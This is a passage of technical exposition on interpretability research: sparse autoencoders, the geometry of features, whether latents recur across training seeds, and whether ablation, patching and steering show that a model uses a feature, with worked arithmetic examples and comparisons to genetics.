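The planted features described so far have each been a single direction, but some properties do not fit on a line. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. A circle suits questions such as which day comes four days after Friday, because the days wrap around as numbers do in modular addition.

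If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle with Monday at 0 degrees, each later day is about 51 degrees further round. A position on the circle takes two numbers, a cosine and a sine, but it would be odd to count them as two features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. The circle of days is irreducible in this sense because its two numbers are not independent (a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0) and both are nonzero for most days.

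An SAE has to cover a circle with straight directions. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire studied this with artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and other shapes. Its paper *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes three outcomes, which depend on how many directions the SAE uses to rebuild each point. In shattering, each spot on the shape has its own latent. In compact capture, a few latents act as shared axes for the whole shape. In dilution, which is in between, a moderate number of latents cover different regions, and neighbouring points share some of them.

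A circle of radius 1 shows why an SAE might break up a curved feature. Latents cannot be negative, so capturing the circle compactly takes four of them, pointing up, down, left and right. These rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at once. If the sparsity penalty has a weight λ of 0.1, the average training loss is about 0.13. Breaking the circle into 36 latents, one every 10 degrees, leaves small errors but needs only one active latent at a time, and the average loss falls to about 0.10. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the 36 fragments, even though the data came from a single circle.

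Goodfire observed dilution in real networks. For example, one latent was active for cold weather and another for extreme heat, and both lay on a single curved structure for temperature. Each label was accurate, but neither latent captured the temperature scale. The researchers then grouped latents by statistical patterns in when they were active, and used these groups to find curved structures in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE can therefore preserve a curved feature even when no single latent corresponds to it. Some of the splitting seen in larger dictionaries could also occur because more latents divide a curve into shorter pieces.

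In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun use a method that groups directions into blocks by design and limits how many blocks can be active at once. An active block can use several of its directions together, so it can represent a position on a surface as well as a strength along a line. The researchers tested the method on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes. Blocks recovered the shapes much more accurately than an SAE did, even when the SAE could use its best directions for each shape, as many as there were in one block.

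That comparison used data made from curved shapes, which suits a method that looks for them, just as data made from sums of straight directions suits an SAE. Fel and colleagues themselves describe any such method as a hypothesis about how a model's representations are structured.

Their results on InceptionV1's curve detectors are better evidence, because nobody planted the structure. Each of these neurons responds to curves at particular angles. An earlier study had used SAE latents to find angles that no single neuron covered. One block represented the whole range of angles continuously. It also had a component that repeats every 180 degrees, which explains why some families of curve neurons had been seen to respond again when the curve is rotated by that amount. The method was not designed to explain that observation.

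In the vision model DINOv3, blocks could use up to 16 dimensions but rarely used more than four. Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in the vision models have two to four dimensions, but a block may sometimes combine separate features that tend to occur together. In an image generator, for example, one block for hats varied the angle of the brim, the shape of the crown and the direction the hat faced, which could be three features or one feature with three dimensions. The irreducibility test used for the days of the week would help to decide, since a brim's angle and a hat's direction can plausibly vary independently.

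### Dividing the weights

Some researchers would rather divide up the network's weights than its activations. In 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed splitting the weights into components that add up to the original network. Each component should be simple, and only a few should be needed for any one input. In the cube and egg network, one component might handle colour and another shape. The method recovered known mechanisms in several small networks.

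Weight components have to reproduce the network's own calculations. This is a clear advantage over SAE latents, which can fail to capture how later layers use an activation, as the object latents did for the cubes and eggs. But many sets of components can add up to the same weights, so researchers also need a measure of simplicity to choose between them, and they could reasonably disagree about which measure to use.

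## Repeating the search in one model: do the same features come back?

Researchers can't choose a real language model's features in advance, but they can search the same model more than once and compare the results. If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) discover units that the model already contains, incidental details of the search, such as the random numbers it starts from, should have little effect on the results, while replacing the trained model with an untrained one should have a large effect. Experiments have only partly confirmed these two predictions.

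### Starting from different random numbers

An SAE starts training with random weights, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. Two SAEs with different seeds could learn the same directions but list them in a different order, so researchers have to pair up their latents before comparing them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents between autoencoders using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1, its closest match, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6.

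They ran the algorithm twice, once for each of a latent's two directions. The SAE uses the encoder direction to measure how strongly the latent is present, and adds the decoder direction to the rebuilt activation. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles, so such matches rarely happen by chance.

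The first two SAEs, with about 32,000 latents each, were trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They received the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order but shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs from different random seeds added matches only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

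Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another run would have found. The problem also occurs outside language models. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.35 between matched latents from different seeds, in SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations.

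Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Their result is strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as canonical. It is weaker evidence against features being real, because when a latent has no match, the second SAE may have captured the same information with different directions rather than missed it.

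### Different directions in the same space

A case of the second kind is easy to construct. Suppose one SAE has latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has latents along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), which are also at right angles to one another. The highest similarity between any latent in the first set and any in the second is 0.67, so under the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no latents, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

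Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in GPT-2, an older language model. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because this matching rule doesn't use the encoder and the models differ greatly in size.

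They then deleted latents of each type to see how much the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions depended on them. Because unstable latents are active less often, they deleted four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Deleting the unstable latents barely reduced the quality of the reconstruction and only slightly worsened the predictions. Deleting a quarter as many stable latents damaged both much more. An automated system also explained the two types differently. It used the word "substring" in 39% of its explanations of unstable latents but only 11% of its explanations of stable ones, which it more often explained in terms of phrases, grammatical roles or broader meanings.

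Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents still occupied much the same space across seeds. The main axes of one dictionary's unstable latents accounted for another dictionary's unstable latents almost as well as that dictionary's own axes did. They reproduced the effect in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

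So some of the earlier disagreement between seeds is about which axes to use, not what information is present. This explanation is limited, because the unstable latents in GPT-2 occupied a space with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, which is large enough to hold a great many different sets of features. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way. Where the explanation does apply, a feature realist can say that a region of activation space is a real part of the model's representation, but needs further evidence to prefer one set of axes within it.

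### How much depends on the training recipe

The share of stable latents varies widely with SAE settings, even when the language model stays the same. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70m and changed the number of latents that could be active at once. With 64 active latents, 64% of the dictionary was stable across all three seeds, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Many latents at 256 were never active, but even among those that were, only about 16% were stable.

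They also showed that researchers can often predict which latents are stable without training a second SAE. They used six statistics from a single run, such as how often a latent is active and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent, the combined prediction ranked the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

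Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region should leave more freedom over where each direction goes. Crowding might have produced false matches, because a latent could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. But matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation close to zero. The agreement was closest in the most crowded regions. This is good evidence that the stable latents are the same latents, rather than arbitrary directions from a shared space.

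Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied the same layer of the same model in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, but found close decoder matches for far fewer latents, under 10% in their ordinary SAEs. Their dictionaries were twice as large, and other training settings differed. When they added a penalty on large weights, the share of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter test rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also disabled about 90% of the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the improvement came from having fewer latents, but they didn't train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

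The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. The SAEs trained on less data still reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, even though most of their latents were different. The paper also proves that two SAEs will converge on the same dictionary as the data grow if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best dictionary and training finds it. Nobody knows whether the objective has only one best dictionary for a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share in GPT-2 stopped falling at about 8%, even when they trained on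 10 billion tokens.

Researchers can increase stability by choosing a different design, but the reconstructions are often less accurate. In GPT-2, SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty had about 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but explained 83% of the variation in the activations. The design with exactly 64 active latents explained 89%. Researchers could reasonably choose different dictionaries for the same layer, depending on whether they want stable latents or accurate reconstructions.

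### Splitting and absorption

Changing the size of the dictionary has more systematic effects. One is feature splitting, in which broad latents divide into narrower ones. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of characters. A larger SAE had three latents instead: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting like this is fairly harmless if researchers notice it, since they can treat the three latents as a group.

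Feature absorption is harder to notice. An SAE may have a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The general latent should be active on "lion", but often it isn't, because the specific latent also represents the fact that the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty explains this, just as it explained the preference for one combined latent over separate colour and shape latents. If the activation for "lion" contains a starts-with-L direction and a lion direction at right angles to it, each at strength 1, two separate latents have a total strength of 2, while a single latent midway between them needs a strength of only about 1.41. The SAE therefore gets a smaller penalty if its "lion" latent includes the first-letter information and the general starts-with-L latent stays inactive. Someone who inspects the general latent will see a convincing list of words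 starting with L, with no sign that "lion" is missing.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for gaps like this. The test measures feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to those that activate it. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They didn't give the model a label for the latent, so a bad label couldn't distort the result.

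Most latents in a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B did well. But of 1,347 latents with excellent interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts do not explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating texts. The study probably underestimates the problem, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude most latents in this SAE, including the rarest. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE designs. An inactive "harmful request" latent is therefore poor evidence that a request is harmless, even if every text that activates the latent is harmful.

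### Are latents complete or atomic?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE might still find a canonical decomposition. They used SAE stitching to test whether dictionaries are complete, and meta-SAEs to test whether latents are atomic, or indivisible.

In SAE stitching, a researcher adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE probably had that information already. For instance, if an activation contains a direction at strength 5 and both SAEs have a latent for it, the combined reconstruction will contain it at strength 10. The researcher can then replace the overlapping latents in the smaller SAE with the larger SAE's versions.

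Leask and colleagues applied this to SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and found both kinds of latent in the larger dictionaries. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latent in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also made much larger errors on text where the "make sure" latent was active, so it was missing something rather than describing the same thing more coarsely. The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, though a much larger one might be complete.

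A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 entries on the directions of a 49,152-latent SAE, using about four entries to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The entries also resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

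These results are good evidence that latents in large dictionaries are often mixtures, but they don't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the rest could include something specific to Einstein. A model might also place Einstein near other scientists because that helps it to generalise, while later layers still use its representation of Einstein as a single unit. Similarly, biologists kept the gene as a unit of function after Benzer divided it. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

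Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead approach atomicity by asking what units people need for an explanation. They propose that a dictionary should form a set of "atomic interpretable units" that meets five criteria. Each concept should have only one latent, every concept should be covered, each latent should stand for one concept, no latent should go unused, and only a few latents should be active on any input. The first four require a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, and the fifth keeps explanations short enough to read.

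Here "atomic" means only that an explanation stops at these units. The list of concepts depends on how much detail someone wants, so a dictionary could meet the criteria for kinds of animal but fail them for individual species. An instrumentalist could accept the whole framework. Zhang and Wang say the criteria are necessary but not sufficient for using latents in causal explanations.

They applied the framework to more than 600 SAEs and looked separately at the latents that account for most of the activity on a typical input. They gave a language model a latent's description and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. It succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The difference between the two groups is small, but one might have hoped the most heavily used latents would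 be the clearest. The dominant latents were also more redundant, with about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

Some near-duplicate latents are active on different tokens. In one SAE on Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". They were almost never active together, but adding either latent's decoder direction to the model's activations had a very similar effect on the output. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Sharding complicates the evidence from different seeds, because two latents with matching decoder directions may be active on quite different texts. This is why Lim and colleagues' check that matched latents are active on the same tokens is important.

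### Random directions and untrained networks

An SAE that has learned a model's features should also do much better than one that hasn't. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes three restricted designs that test this. One fixes the decoder directions at random values, and another fixes the encoder directions at random values. The third, called soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction move but keeps its similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The main tests used a layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 74,000 latents.

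Several standard scores hardly separated the handicapped SAEs from normal ones:

- **Automated interpretability**, which tests whether a written description predicts when a latent is active, was 0.88 for a soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the normal version.
- **Sparse probing**, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, was 0.70 for both a normal SAE and one with fixed random decoder directions.
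- **Causal editing**, which tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French, was about as good for soft-frozen SAEs as for normal ones.

The SAEs differed more in reconstruction. A normal SAE explained 85% of the variation in the activations, a soft-frozen one 79%, and those with fixed encoder or decoder directions about 60%. The SAEs with fixed directions also did clearly worse at causal editing, scoring around 0.6, while normal ones scored above 0.7.

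The soft-frozen results still allow for substantial learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. That is a lot in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But the probing result is hard to dismiss, because those decoder directions never moved. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often track a common concept, so a high probing score is weak evidence that the dictionary as a whole is right.

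In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs scored about as well on reconstruction and automated interpretability for the random models as for the trained ones. The interpretability scores were closest for the largest models. As a control, they replaced each input token with fresh random noise, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

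The control suggests that interpretable latents can come from the input text rather than from training. A random network has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the words in its input, so an SAE can find a latent for a particular word, and a label naming that word will be accurate. Finding such a latent repeatedly doesn't show that it has a function in the network, just as the reproducible biochemical activity behind ENCODE's 80% figure didn't show that the DNA was functional.

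Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random models, in how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In random models, most latents remained active on only one or a few tokens. The number of tokens is only a rough guide to abstraction, however, since a latent with no coherent meaning could also be active on many.

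When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised copy of GPT-2, a much smaller share of latents recurred across seeds, although some still had high interpretability scores. This is the best evidence that stability depends on something GPT-2 learned. The method was the same in both cases, so it cannot alone explain why so many latents recurred in the trained model.

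### When a shared bias recurs

Finding the same features again is less informative when the searches were similar. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection from Google DeepMind, had started from the same random seed. Another group had used this collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and some of their success probably came from the shared starting point. Ghosh and colleagues' runs may have shared a seed too. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been independent.

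The similarity between two latents can depend more on where they started than on what they learned. Suppose each latent keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction and learns a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. If two latents start in unrelated directions and learn exactly the same component, their similarity is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which fails the usual test. If they start in the same direction and learn unrelated components, their similarity is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which nearly passes.

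Different seeds remove this problem but leave other shared influences. The main seed experiments used the same data in the same order for every SAE, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes the latents easier to match. All the SAEs in a comparison also had the same objective. If merging "lion" with "starts with L" lowers the training loss for one seed, it also does so for the others, so the same gap in the general latent can appear in every dictionary. Tests on artificial data with known answers showed that SAEs can favour common features over rare ones, and changing the seed doesn't correct that.

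A method can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives essentially the same answer every time. But it can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so if the network uses superposition, the analysis must miss most of the features. Likewise, geneticists learned more from Yanofsky's comparison of a gene with its protein than they could have from repeating Morgan's crosses.

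Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise argue that recurrence across SAEs does not by itself show that a latent has been interpreted correctly. Still, a latent that appears with only one seed is a poor candidate for a unit that every sound method would find, and the low match rates for large dictionaries make it unlikely that any current SAE provides a canonical decomposition. Stable latents are better candidates for real features, especially since GPT-2's predictions get worse when they are left out of the reconstruction. But latents with matching activity may not play the same role in the computation, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to intervene on the latents to test this.

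## Interventions: does changing a feature show that the model uses it?

A latent that recurs with every random seed may still play no part in the model's computation. To test whether it does, researchers change the latent, or the direction it stands for, and observe the output. If the output changes as expected, they often conclude that the model uses the feature. Philosophers of science have debated the same inference in physics, where the question is whether being able to manipulate something shows that it is real.

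### Hacking's argument

Ian Hacking gave the best-known version in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He described physicists searching for quarks, who changed the electric charge on a small ball of niobium, a metal, by spraying it with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterpart. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". Electrons had once been a hypothesis, but physicists now relied on their causal powers to investigate something else. On this argument, we should believe in electrons even if our theories about them later change.

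One objection is that people can manipulate a thing successfully while being wrong about what it is. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley heated lead oxide in hydrogen and recovered metallic lead. The hydrogen had removed the oxygen, but Priestley thought the hydrogen was phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that metals supposedly lost when they burned, and that he had put it back. Similarly, a researcher can make a model refuse requests by adding a "refusal" direction. This shows that the direction affects refusals, but it might represent danger, or the start of an apology.

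Electrons existed before anyone sprayed them, but a researcher who adds a direction to an activation may be adding a pattern that the model never produces itself. The output will still change if later layers respond to that pattern. Hacking's argument therefore applies to features only if the unmodified model produces the pattern and relies on it.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The usual interventions are arithmetic on an activation h and a direction d of length one. Ablation removes the direction from h, steering adds a chosen amount of it, and patching replaces its reading (the dot product of h and d) with its reading on another input. The table applies each to the activation (2, 0, 3) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which give a reading of 3.6.

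| Intervention | Formula | New activation | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h·d)d | (−0.16, 0, 0.12) | 0 |
| Steering at strength 2 | h + 2d | (3.2, 0, 4.6) | 5.6 |
| Patching from an input with a reading of 1 | h + (1 − 3.6)d | (0.44, 0, 0.92) | 1 |

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates patching with landmarks. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation at one point in the network. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the activation at that point with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", that point probably carries information about the landmark's location. Researchers can patch a whole activation, as here, or only its component along one direction.

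Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature on the inputs tried, and steering tests whether adding it is enough to change the behaviour. Patching uses a strength that occurs naturally, which steering often doesn't. Researchers usually average the results of all three over many prompts, which can hide opposite effects on different prompts. As Joshi and colleagues point out, finding that an edit raises refusals overall doesn't establish that it would have prevented one particular jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request.

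Editing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent takes an extra precaution, because the SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly. If a researcher changes a latent and gives the model the rebuilt activation, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an error-preserving edit, which adds only the intended change to the original activation:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

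Here D contains the dictionary's directions, z contains the latents' original strengths, and z′ contains the edited strengths. Suppose the activation is (3, 4, 1) and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 4, 0), using one latent with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) at strength 5. Later layers compute the activation's first number plus five times its third, so the original output is 3 + 5 × 1 = 8. The researcher lowers the latent's strength from 5 to 3.

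| Edit | Activation given to the model | Output | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt activation, latent unchanged | (3, 4, 0) | 3 | −5 |
| Rebuilt activation, latent lowered to 3 | (1.8, 2.4, 0) | 1.8 | −6.2 |
| Error-preserving edit, latent lowered to 3 | (1.8, 2.4, 1) | 6.8 | −1.2 |

Most of the apparent effect in the second row does not come from the latent. The error-preserving edit removes this problem, but it may still create an activation that the model would never produce. Researchers can partly check for this by using only strengths that the latent takes on real inputs, and by comparing the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

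### How a patch can open a dormant route

Even a carefully controlled edit can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input. It turns the input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

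Now take a base input of 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 3, with activation (3, 0, 3). A researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The direction's reading is 3/√2 on the source and 1/√2 on the base, a difference of √2.
2. Adding √2 times the direction to the base activation gives (2, 1, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly the answer for the source input.

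The patch is a complete success by the usual standard, even though the third number, which normally carries the answer, is still 1. The patch read a difference from the number that doesn't affect the output and wrote part of it into the number that is normally zero. Patching either of those numbers alone would not have changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. Given text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the model has to predict "Anna". Earlier work had shown that some attention heads, the components that move information between words, signal the position of the repeated name. Later heads use this signal to predict the other name. A layer of ordinary neurons between the two groups seemed to contribute almost nothing.

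The researchers searched that layer with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it makes the model give the source input's answer. They patched between texts with the names in opposite orders and measured the drop in the model's preference for the correct name, in log odds, where a 100% drop would leave no preference. Patching the entire layer gave −8%, a slight increase in the preference. Patching only the learned direction gave 46.7%.

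They then split the direction in two. The layer's output weights map one part to zero, and patching that part had no effect. Patching the other part alone gave only 13.5%. The large effect therefore depended on combining the two parts, as in the three-number network. Many such combinations are possible because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output.

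This result may also explain why other researchers could change a fact in a language model by editing layers where patching gave no sign that the model stored it. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple kind of weight edit, so such an edit can work by opening a dormant route, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

### Is the dormant route an illusion?

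Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that these effects could reveal real causal structure that is normally hidden. The three-number network shows why the two sides can agree on the arithmetic. Moving its activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 0, 3) raises the output by 2. Splitting that change into three directions at right angles gives the following effects:

| Direction patched | Effect on the output |
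|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +2 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +2 |
| All three together | +2 |

One can describe the first direction as opening a dormant route or as half of a pair whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that neither description is better for this tiny network, since rotating the middle layer would swap the directions' roles. In GPT-2, however, a similar rotation would have to mix numbers from physically separate components. They also think it implausible that so many layers contain genuine variables that happen to cancel. Their argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the model's architecture determines which divisions are natural.

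In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make part of this dispute measurable. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole, the combined effect of the others must oppose it, so the larger effect doesn't show that the direction isolates the feature more cleanly.

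They illustrate this with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, completing movie reviews. They measure each effect as a multiple of the change produced by switching the entire input from a positive review to a negative one. Just before the output, patching the whole activation gives exactly 1, while patching the direction learned by DAS gives 2.98. At the word "cherished" in an earlier layer, patching the whole activation gives 0.10, and patching the learned direction gives 0.86. Most of that 0.86 disappears if they prevent the patch from changing later heads' attention patterns.

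Much of the excess comes from how DAS is trained. Its usual objective rewards a direction for pushing the output further, even beyond the output for the source input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of switching the input, most of the excess at the final activation disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole activation beside every learned effect. This check would have flagged the GPT-2 direction that scored 46.7%, against −8% for the whole activation. But it compares only the sizes of effects, so it would miss a dormant route whose effect exactly matches that of the whole activation, as in the three-number network.

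### When removing a feature changes nothing

Ablation can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a component that the model uses. If two components carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one has no effect. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first mapped GPT-2's name-predicting circuit, found an example. When they disabled all the heads that seemed to copy the correct name, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over.

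Geneticists had already met this problem with knockouts, in which they delete or disable a gene to learn what it does. In brewer's yeast, deleting any one of about 80% of the genes has no obvious effect on cells growing in a rich nutrient medium. Some of these genes have a duplicate that compensates for the loss. In 2003 Zhenglong Gu and colleagues estimated that this explains at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

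Other genes matter only in conditions that a rich laboratory medium doesn't provide. In 2008, Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues reported on 1,144 tests of the yeast deletion strains under different chemical and environmental stresses. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition, though most of the genome would have seemed dispensable in tests on the rich medium alone.

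Similarly, ablating a latent on one set of prompts is poor evidence that the model never uses it. Researchers can ablate groups of related latents together and try a much wider range of inputs. But with enough conditions, nearly every gene deletion affects something, and many of those effects will be indirect. A yeast strain's slower growth shows that the missing gene matters, but not what the gene does. Likewise, a change in some output on some prompt after ablating a latent is, alone, little support for the latent's label.

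### Latents with the right direction and no effect

A latent can match a feature's direction almost perfectly yet fail to respond when the feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested how often this happens in a small network with 32 planted features and only eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well. Bal trained SAEs on its activations, matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction, and then ablated and steered the matched latents.

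In a poorly trained SAE, all 22 features matched a latent with a similarity of at least 0.90, but 17 of the matches were causally inert, meaning that the latent was never active when its feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, two of 22 were inert. Bal also looked for 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2. Seven had a close match, and one of these was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but the inert one shows that the problem isn't confined to artificial data.

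Some latents in these TopK SAEs were inert because stronger latents always displaced them. The other inert latents came from pairs of features that the network stored in opposite directions. The matching rule ignored signs, so it could match one latent to both features. That latent was active for only one of them, because latent activations can't be negative.

For the other feature, the latent was "read-inert", meaning that ablating it had no effect and monitoring it would never reveal the feature. Yet subtracting the latent's direction from the activation still steered that feature strongly and specifically. A matching rule that respected signs would reject these pairs, so their number depends as much on a common scoring rule as on SAEs. The pairs still show that steering through a latent can work even when the latent is useless for detecting the feature.

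### Steering a model into another language

Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *CLaS-Bench*, a benchmark for controlling a model's language. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of 70 questions in each of 32 languages and tried to make it answer in a different one. They measured how often the answer was in the right language and how relevant it was to the question. Each method's score is the harmonic mean of the two, which penalises doing badly on either. For instance, a method with 90% of answers in the right language and a relevance of 30% scores 45.

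The best method subtracted the average activation for the source language from the average for the target language, then added the resulting direction as the model generated text. It scored 84.5. The SAE version did the same with the latents' average strengths and scored 42.3. Simply asking the model in English to answer in the target language scored 67.7.

The SAE latents may have done worse than the plain directions for reasons other than being worse units. Ready-made SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers, so the researchers had far fewer layers to choose from for the SAE than for the plain direction. They chose layer 20 for the plain direction and layer 25 for the SAE. The SAEs' training data may also have covered some languages poorly.

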